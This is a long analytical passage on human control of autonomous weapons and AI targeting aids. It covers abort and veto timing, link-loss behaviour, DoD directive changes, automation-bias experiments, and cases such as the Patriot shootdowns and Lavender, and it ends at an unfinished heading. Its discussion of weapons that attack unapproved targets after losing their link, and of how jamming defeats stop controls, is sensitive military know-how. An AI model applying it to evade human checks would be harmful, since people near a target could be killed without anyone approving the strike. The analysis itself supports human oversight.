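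In the Air Force account *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) states that the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently and never had to during the dogfights. This does not show that they could have prevented a collision. Kohler also reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, two aircraft on a collision course would have had about 1.1 seconds left, too little for a pilot to recognise a mistake and correct it.

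Automatic protection presumably did much to keep the aircraft safe. Bill Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, that the aircraft's "safety trips" protected it very well and that every test was considered low risk. If automatic limits catch most errors before a pilot has to, the absence of human takeovers is only weak evidence of how well the AI flew, though it is better evidence that the combination of software, limits and careful test planning worked.

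The limits mattered because the AI was at first trained without some of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and that the team added one before flying. Without such a rule, software trained to win simulated fights is not penalised for manoeuvres that would break a real aircraft.

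In September 2024 a runtime filter flew on the same aircraft with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes how the pilot deliberately pushed against the safety limits while the filter blended his commands with those of a backup controller instead of switching abruptly between them. The filter met all 14 test points. This supports the idea that such a filter can work whether a human or a machine is flying, at least for limits that engineers can express as numbers.

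### Changing the software in flight

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft have nobody on board to act as a safety pilot, so their designers separate two kinds of software. Flight autonomy performs basic operations and keeps the aircraft safe. Mission autonomy, which one officer called "essentially the pilot in the seat", works out how to carry out an order.

On 24 February 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A switched mission software in flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reports that Shield AI's Hivemind took over at a set point for a series of tests, which Anduril's own Lattice then repeated before the aircraft landed. Earlier that month, General Atomics' YFQ-42A had flown with a third program, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick, without switching software in flight. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission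 autonomy software* reports that an operator turned on the autonomy from a ground console and sent mission-level commands for more than four hours. In April, Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft switched among three programs in one flight, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026).

The Air Force wants to update mission software often without putting basic airworthiness in doubt, and separating it from flight software makes that plausible. But mission programs may still carry out the same order differently. Told to "defend this point", one might turn an intruder away at 20 kilometres and another might fly to within 500 metres of it. Flight software that checks only for collisions and overstress would accept both. A commander therefore needs to know which program is flying and how it tends to interpret orders.

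Which manoeuvres a machine may make without asking matters more as orders become broader. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A general instructions, which the onboard software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Hivemind had flown several of the aircraft in formation and carried out tactics for long-range air combat. In such an arrangement, the pilot approves a purpose and the software chooses nearly all the movement.

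### When software proposes and a person chooses

Lockheed Martin (2025) tested a narrower arrangement for route changes. In a demonstration announced that December, a Stalker drone had a simulated fuel problem. Within seconds, software at the ground station generated several new plans and showed them to the operator. Once the operator picked one, the software gave the Stalker's tasks to a second drone and ordered the Stalker home.

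This arrangement keeps a human in the loop for a manoeuvre. It suits fuel shortages because they normally leave minutes to decide, and because the choice affects more than safety, since sending the second drone may leave another task undone. But the operator can choose only among the plans on the screen, and the aircraft keeps burning fuel while the system waits for an answer. Any system of this kind needs a default action in case the operator does not respond, and whoever sets that default makes part of the decision in advance.

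### Crossing ahead of a ferry

Traffic rules for ships complicate the idea of a monitor acting at the last safe moment. Suppose an unmanned naval boat meets a ferry approaching from its right. Under the international collision regulations of 1972, the boat must give way, should act early and substantially, and should avoid crossing ahead of the ferry if circumstances allow. The ferry is supposed to hold its course and speed at first, so its captain relies on seeing the boat turn.

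A monitor built like the F-16's might wait until the boat is 100 metres from another vessel and then turn it sharply. The calculated pass would be safe, but by then the other vessel's captain may have given up waiting and turned into the boat's new path. An unmanned boat's safety limit has to account for how other crews will interpret its movements, as well as its distance from them.

There is usually time to involve a person. A ferry two kilometres away, closing at 20 metres a second, leaves 100 seconds to respond. An operator can check the planned turn when the radio link is working, but the software still needs to handle the encounter alone in case the link fails. The regulations also allow a vessel to depart from the ordinary rules to avoid immediate danger, an exception that is much harder to program than a minimum distance.

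### Rules for force and rules for movement

American weapons policy does little to regulate manoeuvres. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the directive behind the three American categories, governs lethal and non-lethal force but not unarmed platforms. One of its stated purposes is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", a term that would not normally include a collision with a ferry or a flight over the wrong area.

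Putting missiles on an aircraft brings it under the directive, but the directive's categories concern targeting, not how the aircraft moves. An armed drone that strays over a border without attacking anything stays in the same category. The main controls on movement are airworthiness approval, safety engineering and commanders' orders.

Safety engineering is mostly concerned with whether the vehicle will hit something or break. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises existing filters for cars because they concentrate on avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They do not check whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its journey and keep out of restricted areas. An aircraft can likewise pass every collision check and still enter a neighbouring country's airspace.

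Engineers can program a border as a limit if they are instructed to. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a filter for keeping an aircraft clear of others and inside a boundary, and tests it in simulations on a model of the X-62A under neural-network control. In the rule above, *m*(*t*) would become the distance left to the border. Conflicts between limits are harder to handle, for example when the only turn that avoids an airliner crosses the border. Most people would choose to cross the border, but the software needs that ranking before take-off. The ranking is a political decision, but an engineer may end up making it when configuring the software.

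### When movement becomes part of the attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". On that definition, flying to a firing position is normally preparation, while a loitering munition's final dive is part of the attack. Close pursuit falls between the two. In a US Navy demonstration in December 2025, two jet drones controlled by Hivemind guarded patrol areas and responded when simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* states that they acted "according to their mission tasking", under a simulated F/A-18 that led the mission. Real intruders might have fired first when they saw two jets coming towards them.

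There is good reason to restrict movements that look threatening to an opponent, but they are not necessarily attacks, since a nervous crew may see an attack in almost any approach. A more useful test for when to require consent seems to be whether a person can still prevent the harm once the movement has begun. An explosive boat that turns towards a ship two kilometres away can still turn back if its radio works. In the last 50 metres it probably cannot, so a person has to consent before then.

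For weapons that strike by colliding, the collision-avoidance software is a natural place to require human consent. During the search, the software can treat every object as something to avoid, but the weapon must exempt one object to hit its target. Designers could make that exemption impossible without release consent and cancel it if the weapon loses track of the object. The software could then fly the search and approach by itself, but it could not begin the final dive at an object that no person had approved.

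## How an attack is stopped, held or abandoned

An operator who has consented to a loitering munition's final dive may then need to stop it, for example because a bus has pulled up beside the target. Whether the operator still can depends on how close the munition is to the target and what means of stopping it the designers built in. Stopping an attack can mean withholding consent before release, putting the attack on hold, aborting it after release, or shutting down or destroying the vehicle.

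### Four safeguards

| Safeguard | Signal it needs | State it leaves the system in | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding consent | None, because the weapon waits for approval | Ready to attack later | A false or mistaken consent gets through, or the system is in a mode that needs no consent |
| Hold | An order to wait, then one to resume | Attack suspended, often with the target still tracked | The order arrives late, or somebody resumes the attack on an outdated picture |
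| Abort after release | An order that reaches the weapon in flight | Attack over, but a live warhead may still be in the air | The link is down, or the weapon is too close to turn away |
| Shutdown or destruction | A power cut, a destruct order or an onboard timer | Out of use, possibly as falling wreckage | The signal or mechanism fails, or the blast and debris hurt people below |

According to AeroVironment (2020), which makes the Switchblade loitering munitions, an operator must complete an arming sequence before an attack, and can withhold consent by not completing it. The company also advertises a "wave-off", which lets the operator cancel an attack "within seconds of impact" and then attack the same target or another one.

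A wave-off is in effect a hold if the operator sends the munition back to the same target vehicle after a nearby bus drives away, and an abort if the operator gives up on that vehicle. Any second dive is a new weapon release and should need new consent, because the scene has changed. AeroVironment says that the munition attacks again "on command" but does not say whether the operator must first repeat the arming sequence.

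After the operator waves off an attack, the munition is still flying with a warhead and a limited battery. The defence reference site GlobalSecurity reports in *Switchblade* that soldiers who lost their first target have diverted the munition to a second one or detonated it. It also lists US Army requirements from January 2022, under which the operator must have a "command destruct" capability. Detonating the munition over an empty field is probably the safest way to end a cancelled attack. But soldiers with five minutes of battery left may be tempted to accept a second target they would otherwise have rejected, and judging it properly takes as long as judging the first.

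Suppose a ship's defensive gun, in automatic mode, fires at any fast object coming towards it, and an operator on board has a hold-fire control. The gun fires without anyone approving each burst, so the operator has to intervene to stop it. If the crew expect a friendly helicopter, the operator can order a hold before it arrives, and the gun will track the helicopter without firing. The order travels through a cable, so an enemy cannot easily jam it. However, the hold leaves the ship exposed if a missile arrives at the same time. The operator cannot stop shells already in the air, so a late hold only prevents the next burst. Cutting the power would also stop the gun firing, but the gun would take longer to bring back into use.

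If the radio link fails while a weapon is waiting for consent, there is no attack, but if the weapon is already diving, an abort order can't reach it and the attack continues. Designers can instead make the munition break off unless the operator keeps sending approval. An enemy could then stop these attacks by placing a jammer beside the target.

A commander may also change their mind after authorising an attack but before the weapon fires. The US Department of Defense's 2021 guide to unmanned-system safety states that the person in command can rescind an authorisation. A cancellation sent over a poor link could arrive before a delayed order to fire, which is another reason for old commands to expire.

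### How much time a person has to refuse

The time left for a human veto can be written as

*t*<sub>veto</sub> = (*d* − *d*<sub>a</sub>) ÷ *v* − *L* − *r*

Here *d* is the weapon's distance from the target, and *d*<sub>a</sub> is the last safe abort distance, the shortest distance at which the weapon can still turn away without harming anyone. The weapon's speed is *v*. The link delay, *L*, is the time the picture takes to reach the operator plus the time the order takes to reach the weapon, and *r* is the time the operator needs to notice a problem and decide.

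Take a munition 2,000 metres from its target, flying at 50 metres a second, with a last safe abort distance of 200 metres. The link delay is 2 seconds and the operator needs 10 seconds. The time left is

(2,000 − 200) ÷ 50 − 2 − 10 = 24 seconds.

The numbers are invented, but the speed is realistic. In 2020, AeroVironment listed the Switchblade 600's dash speed as 115 miles an hour (about 51 metres a second). The company's *Switchblade 600* now lists "100+" miles an hour (about 45 metres a second or more).

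The bus can therefore appear up to 24 seconds after the munition passes the 2,000-metre mark. By then the munition has flown another 1,200 metres and is 800 metres from the target. If the bus appears any later, the operator cannot save it, although the munition itself could still turn away for another 12 seconds. In general, the veto ends at a distance of

*d*<sub>a</sub> + *v* × (*L* + *r*).

At 50 metres a second, a munition 200 metres from its target is 4 seconds from impact. The claim that an attack can be cancelled "within seconds of impact" could therefore be true of the munition even if the operator's last chance to veto came 12 seconds before the munition reached that distance. An operator who was already watching the right part of the screen and needed only 2 seconds to react could veto the attack until the munition was 400 metres away.

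A late abort also requires live video. The War Zone's *Secretive Army Suicide Drone Smashed Mock Air Defenses During Advanced War Games* describes an operator seeing through the munition's camera until impact and being able to adjust its course very late in the dive. In a test described in the U.S. Army's *Potent anti-armor munition integrated into MQ-9 at Yuma Proving Ground*, an operator steered a Switchblade 600 by satellite while an MQ-9 Reaper drone relayed its video. The Army gives no figure for the delay. If the satellite was in geostationary orbit, signal travel time alone would put about half a second between an event and the arrival of the operator's response, during which the munition would fly about 25 metres. This delay is short compared with the operator's thinking time, and the greater drawback may be that the abort depends on two links, either of which can fail.

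The operator of the ship's gun has no such margin. A missile 4,000 metres away and flying at 800 metres a second arrives in 5 seconds. An operator who needs 10 seconds cannot veto the shot, even if there is no link delay and the gun can wait until the last instant to fire. A veto would be possible only if the ship detected the missile more than 8,000 metres away. If the ship detects it closer than that, a human can decide only whether to switch the gun to automatic mode.

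The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is a less demanding standard than preventing every wrongful shot. If a supervised gun mistakes a friendly helicopter for a missile, the operator may be too late to save it but still able to stop the gun before it fires on another.

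### When the link is lost

No order can reach a weapon that has lost contact, so somebody has to decide before launch what it will do if the link is lost and how long it will wait before treating the link as lost. A munition flying at 50 metres a second covers 250 metres during a five-second wait, but one that reacts at once will abandon attacks whenever the signal briefly drops.

A reusable aircraft can return to base. This saves the aircraft and ends the attack, but an enemy with a good jammer can then turn back every aircraft within range. The aircraft must also find its way, possibly without satellite navigation, and land with its weapons still on board. A small munition may be unable to return. By AeroVironment's figures, a Switchblade 600 takes about 23 minutes to fly 40 kilometres at its minimum listed cruising speed. The round trip would take about 46 minutes, and the listed endurance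 is "40+" minutes.

Loitering gives the link time to recover and the operator another chance to look at the scene, but it uses up the battery and gives the enemy more time to shoot the munition down. Loitering also only postpones the decision, because the designers must still specify what happens when the battery runs low.

Self-destruction ends the attack if the mechanism works. It has to start automatically, for instance from a timer, because the operator cannot send a destruct order over the broken link. The user loses a munition every time, and the explosion may kill someone if the munition is above a village. Checking the munition's position against a map before it explodes reduces that danger, if the position reading is accurate.

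The last option is to continue the attack on the target the operator selected. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could do this. This option preserves the most military value, especially against an enemy who protects important targets with jammers, but nobody can call off the attack if civilians arrive. The tracking software may also drift from the selected vehicle to a similar one nearby, causing the weapon to attack a target that no person chose.

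Based on the veto calculation, a compromise between these choices could be for a munition to loiter or break off if it loses its link early, and to continue if it loses it late. If the munition in the example loses its link at 2,000 metres, continuing gives up 24 seconds in which a person could have intervened. At 600 metres, continuing gives up much less, because it is already too late for the operator to respond to a new danger. However, an order that the operator had already sent might still be lost in those last seconds.

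Newer munitions can do more without a link, which makes it more pressing to decide what they should do when the link fails. According to the trade outlet Army Recognition, the Switchblade 400 can help classify and track targets when interference degrades communications. The operator can still wave off an attack, and the munition requires operator authorisation in the final phase. These features can work together as long as some signal gets through. If the link fails completely before the operator authorises the attack, the munition must either abandon it or proceed without authorisation.

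### What the American directive says, in 2012 and 2023

Under the 2023 text of the directive on autonomous weapons, weapons should complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". For example, a commander might authorise a drone to attack inside a five-kilometre square until noon. If the drone finds a tank at 11:58 but needs three minutes to reach it, the drone must break off or an operator must agree to the extra minute.

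The 2012 version from the Department of Defense mentioned a timeframe but no area. The 2023 version adds the area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". It also requires weapons to "obtain" further input before continuing, whereas the 2012 version required them only to "seek" it. A drone that requested more time and received no reply could arguably have satisfied the 2012 wording, but it would clearly fail the 2023 wording.

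Another change is in the opposite direction. In 2012, testing, training and doctrine had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, but since 2023 they have had to provide "sufficient confidence". The new wording may simply be more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave in every battle.

When communications were degraded or lost, the 2012 directive also barred semi-autonomous weapons carried on or built into unmanned platforms from attacking any target an operator had not already selected. The 2021 safety guide recommends, but does not require, the same limit for a weapon that loses contact.

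The 2023 text omits this rule. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of "failure", and calls for designs that minimise the probability and consequences of failures. But its glossary says this does not mean reducing risk to the lowest possible level "by never engaging targets". The clause on time and area does not supply the rule either. If the drone in the example loses its link at 11:30, well inside its square, it is still within its limits, so the clause does not require it to stop.

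The omission may have little practical effect. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact falls outside the semi-autonomous category and would normally need approval from senior officials. The 2012 text also sent such drones to senior officials for review rather than banning them. This fits the view of Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the revision and who called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Still, the old rule was easier to test, because an engineer could cut the link and watch what the weapon did, whereas whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on what somebody intends it to do.

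The 2023 definitions may imply a stricter rule for operator-supervised weapons. Their operators must be able to end engagements even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the glossary counts jamming as a cause of failure. Suppose an unmanned boat carries a defensive gun that a person ashore supervises by radio. If jamming cuts the link and the gun keeps choosing targets, the boat arguably no longer meets the definition. The simplest remedy would be to make the gun cease fire when it loses contact, but this would leave the boat defenceless against an enemy who jams the radio before attacking. The directive does not state this stricter rule explicitly, and officials might read the definition more loosely.

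These clauses may soon change. The White House order of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that limited the ability of commanders and operators "to exercise human judgement over the use of force" (Gallego, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December.

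### Does a stop control amount to human control?

Manufacturers sometimes present the operator's power to intervene as evidence that a person controls the weapon. Just Security reports, for example, that Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop". Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* includes the ability to intervene before an engagement among the factors that determine how much control people have. China has proposed that being impossible to terminate should be one mark of an unacceptable autonomous weapon.

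The argument is weaker if the weapon fires by default. An operator who falls asleep, looks at another screen or cannot decide then in effect allows the attack. Jamming, which is common in Ukraine, has the same result.

Some invented numbers show how much the default matters. Suppose that software has chosen a wrong target. The operator has a 50% chance of recognising the mistake and an 80% chance of responding in time, and the link has a 90% chance of working. If these chances are independent, a stop control prevents the attack only when all three go well:

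0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of wrongful attacks prevented.

If the weapon needs the operator's consent instead, a wrongful attack goes ahead only when the operator misses the mistake, responds in time and has a working link. That also happens 36% of the time, so the consent requirement prevents 64% of wrongful attacks. But even if the operator recognises every correct target, 28% of correct attacks fail because the answer comes too late or never arrives. Commanders who prefer a stop control are usually trying to avoid that loss, which is a good reason when a gun is defending a crew against missiles.

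Neither arrangement helps much if the operator has no reason to intervene. Suppose the software labels a timber lorry as a missile launcher, and the picture is too blurred to reveal the mistake. The operator will never use the stop control, so it prevents none of these attacks. The consent requirement prevents 28% of them, but only because the operator sometimes answers too slowly or the link breaks.

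A stop control can also make commanders more willing to begin an attack. US Army officials quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) said the munitions in the service's LASSO programme would let soldiers abort if, for instance, the enemy used human shields. They said soldiers could also attack targets previously ruled out because other munitions would have caused more collateral damage. This may be reasonable, since the alternative is often a larger weapon that nobody can call back. But if commanders approve attacks near civilians partly because they can abort them, a failed abort puts more people at risk than it would have under the earlier, more cautious practice.

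Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that setting limits beforehand is also a form of human control. A commander who allows a ship's gun to fire only at objects approaching faster than 300 metres a second, in one sector and for one hour, has ruled out helicopters and almost every civilian aircraft. These limits need no radio link and do not depend on anyone's reaction time. At sea, they may protect civilians better than a tired operator with a hold-fire button.

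How much the limits protect civilians depends on what else in the area could be mistaken for a target. Suppose that a drone may attack anything on a certain road that its software identifies as a missile launcher. Thirty civilian vehicles pass every hour, and the software mistakes one in a hundred for a launcher. The expected number of mistakes in an hour is 30 × 0.01 = 0.3, and the chance of at least one is roughly 26%. Cutting the period to ten minutes reduces that chance to about 5%. In a town where 600 civilian vehicles pass every hour, the same error rate gives an expected six mistakes an hour, and even a ten-minute limit leaves about a 63% chance of at least one.

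Limits set beforehand give a commander control over a class of possible attacks, but they do not put a human in the loop for any particular one. They can fail, for example if false navigation signals lead the drone to search the wrong road. They also cannot account for something the commander did not foresee. If a school bus is parked beside a launcher, the launcher still meets the limits on target, place and time. A person watching through the camera might call off the attack, if the link works and there is time. When a commander expects to have neither a working link nor enough time, the permitted area and period need to be small enough that a bus is unlikely to turn up.

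## Where machine decision aids and their human reviewers fail

An operator with a working link and plenty of time may still approve a wrong attack because software has mislabelled the target. Armed forces increasingly use decision aids to find and rank targets, because their cameras and radars collect more data than analysts can review. A person usually reviews the software's proposals. The number of wrong attacks that pass this review depends on how often the software errs, how often the reviewer notices, and how rare real targets are among the objects the sensors detect.

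### What appears on the reviewer's screen

The simplest output of a targeting aid is a detection, like the labelled box on the patrol operator's screen, often with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Larger systems combine detections with other intelligence to produce a ranked list of nominations. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, merges satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven also uses Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. Such a draft may make a nomination look better checked than it is, because the model presumably writes it from the same data that produced the nomination.

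None of these outputs establishes what the people near a target intend. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) gives the example of a child crouching beside a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues that soldiers read such scenes from context and behaviour, while software only compares pixels with patterns it has learned. Soldiers also misread intent, but they can recognise when an image is ambiguous and keep watching.

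An aid also cannot count civilians its sensors do not detect. If the patrol aircraft's camera views the launcher from the south, a family in the house behind it does not appear in the image, and "no people detected" means only that none were visible from that side.

Old data are harder to notice because a recent image of a building can appear beside a ten-year-old record of its use. Software can compare the dates if the records are dated and someone has programmed the check.

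Decision aids also miss real targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them.

### Why most nominations can be wrong

Suppose the patrol aircraft's software examines 1,000 objects along a road, and 20 of them are missile launchers. The software detects 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. It then produces

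20 × 0.95 = 19 correct nominations and 980 × 0.05 = 49 false ones.

Of the 68 nominations, 49 (72%) are wrong. The software rarely misclassifies an object, but harmless objects outnumber launchers 49 to 1, so even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are launchers.

Human reviewers improve matters, though perhaps less than people expect. If they keep all 19 launchers and reject 80% of the false nominations, about 10 false ones remain, and 34% of the approvals are wrong. If they reject only 20%, about 39 remain and 67% of the approvals are wrong. In general,

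share of approvals that are wrong = *N* × *f* × (1 − *r*) ÷ [*N* × *f* × (1 − *r*) + *G* × *d*]

where *G* is the number of genuine targets and *N* the number of other objects, *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate, and *r* is the share of false nominations that reviewers reject. To bring wrong approvals down to 5%, the reviewers would have to reject 98% of the false nominations. Better software can do as much as good reviewers. If the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 1%, only 34% of the nominations would be wrong before anyone had looked at them.

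The share of nominations that are wrong depends just as much on the mix of objects. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were launchers, the same software would make 190 correct nominations and 40 false ones, so only 17% of its nominations would be wrong. A trial on a range full of target vehicles can therefore make an aid look far more dependable than it will be on a country road.

The same problem affects confidence scores. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, imagines a commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike on a nomination with a score of 0.94. The commander cannot tell from the score alone how likely the object is to be a target, because that also depends on how common targets are in the area. Suppose engineers set the scores using test images in which half the objects were targets. In those images, a score of 0.94 means odds of about 16 to 1 that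 the object is a target. On a road where only 2% of objects are targets, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of even, so the same score means odds of about 1 to 3, or a 24% chance.

Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, according to Pentagon data reported by Military Times. A single accuracy figure is a poor measure of safety because it does not separate missed targets, such as a launcher that may kill soldiers later, from false alarms, which may get a lorry driver killed immediately.

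### How readily people accept wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, partly determines whether reviewers reject 80% of false nominations or 20%. It can lead people to act on a wrong output, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alert. Reviewers may also reject good advice because it came from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

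*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's and practised five times with feedback. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft. In most rounds, they received advice after answering, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

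Participants with the least background in AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% among those with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The pattern is plausible, but only 25 participants answered both of the study's factual questions about AI correctly, so the top of the scale may represent few people. Some of the advice was also right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants had good reason to take advice, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, when guessing would give 2.5.

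*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later experiment that gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the survey group in 9.0%. In trials with wrong AI advice, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimated switching rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the survey group.

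Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. The cadets' figure is too high if it includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. The paper describes the sample as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519).

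The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging but weak evidence about operators in combat. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years after the public did, and may have tried harder at a task close to their future work. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, while an operator may spend months with software that is almost always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The experiment also could not test whether people fail to act when no alert appears.

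### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a missile hit a British Tornado and killed both crew members, and on 2 April another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

Britain's military board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were too broad, and the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. The US Defense Science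 Board, which advises the Pentagon, also criticised the Patriot's heavily automated operation and the poor performance of the identification equipment.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Organisational habits made the error more dangerous because crews followed the automated settings by default. In the Tornado's case, the crew did decide to fire, so a rule requiring human consent would have changed nothing. They needed a reason to doubt the classification, but their training, the missing identification signal and the shortage of time all discouraged doubt.

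### Mistakes without software

People also attack the wrong targets when no computer advises them. Ramos describes a firefight in the Afghan mountains in August 2009, when his platoon had already been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers on their own side. Ramos thinks software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, although he opposes letting software make the decision.

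Crews sometimes overrule a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

In the West Point experiment, unaided cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly with a clear view and no time limit, which gives a rough estimate of human error. An aid that was right 90% of the time on the same pictures would beat them. This is a strong reason to compare people alone, software alone and the two together under the conditions of real use, rather than comparing software with a perfect human reviewer.

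Pairing a decision aid with a human reviewer helps most when they make different mistakes. A reviewer who knows that foresters work on a road may recognise a timber lorry that the software has labelled a launcher. The pairing helps little when both depend on the same blurred image. Several human reports can also be wrong together, as in Ramos's platoon, because people who expect an enemy may all interpret the same movement as one.

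### Lavender and the length of a review

The Israeli army used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search databases of suspected militants. Accounts differ on how long reviewers spent on each of its suggestions. An April 2024 investigation by the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that officers approved suggestions after about 20 seconds and treated them as equivalent to human analysis.

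According to The Cove's summary of the exchange, the army acknowledged that the system existed but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The army said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it" and called the outlets' figures "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, say the claim that operators had only seconds is probably incorrect. In their account, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

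Without logs of individual approvals, outsiders cannot tell whether a 20-second review was adequate. It might be enough if analysts had already spent hours on the same person, but reckless if nobody had. A low confidence threshold would be dangerous even with slower reviews, because it sends reviewers more false nominations. Commanders who set the threshold are therefore partly responsible for the errors that reviewers miss.

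The list reportedly contained 37,000 people, though that figure is also disputed. One person could review a list of that length in about 206 hours at 20 seconds per name, or in about 2,060 hours, roughly one working year, at 200 seconds per name. An army could easily spare that much labour, so if officers did decide in 20 seconds, haste or trust in the system is a better explanation than a shortage of staff.

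### How many vehicles one person can supervise

An operator who controls several drones has to divide their attention, which shortens each review. Researchers who study the supervision of robots estimate the limit with a formula called fan-out:

vehicles per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If each drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to four others while the first flies alone, for a total of five (60 ÷ 15 + 1). If a proper look at a target raises the interaction time to 45 seconds, the operator can handle about two (60 ÷ 45 + 1 ≈ 2.3).

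This is an upper limit, because it assumes the drones need attention one after another. Suppose five drones each find a possible launcher at the same moment, and each decision takes 45 seconds. The fifth drone waits three minutes for the operator. If it needs consent to attack, the launcher may have gone by then. If it attacks unless someone stops it, a munition 2,000 metres from its target and flying at 50 metres a second will strike after 40 seconds, before the operator has made the first decision.

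Operators also need time to recall what each drone was doing. An extra 5 seconds for this would raise the interaction time from 15 seconds to 20 and cut the number of drones from five to four.

An operator can supervise five drones and still spend 45 seconds on each only if each drone can fly alone for 180 seconds. More autonomy in flight can therefore give operators more time to judge targets, but the commander may prefer to give them more drones instead.

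Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses raised this problem at a congressional hearing in September. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI governance researcher, questioned whether a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told lawmakers. The operator in the example has an approval button for each of the five drones but not enough time to use them all well.

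Decision aids can also shrink headquarters staff. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven and twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand support staff in the Iraq war. A smaller staff may include fewer people who know that a building on the target list has changed its use.

### The school in Minab

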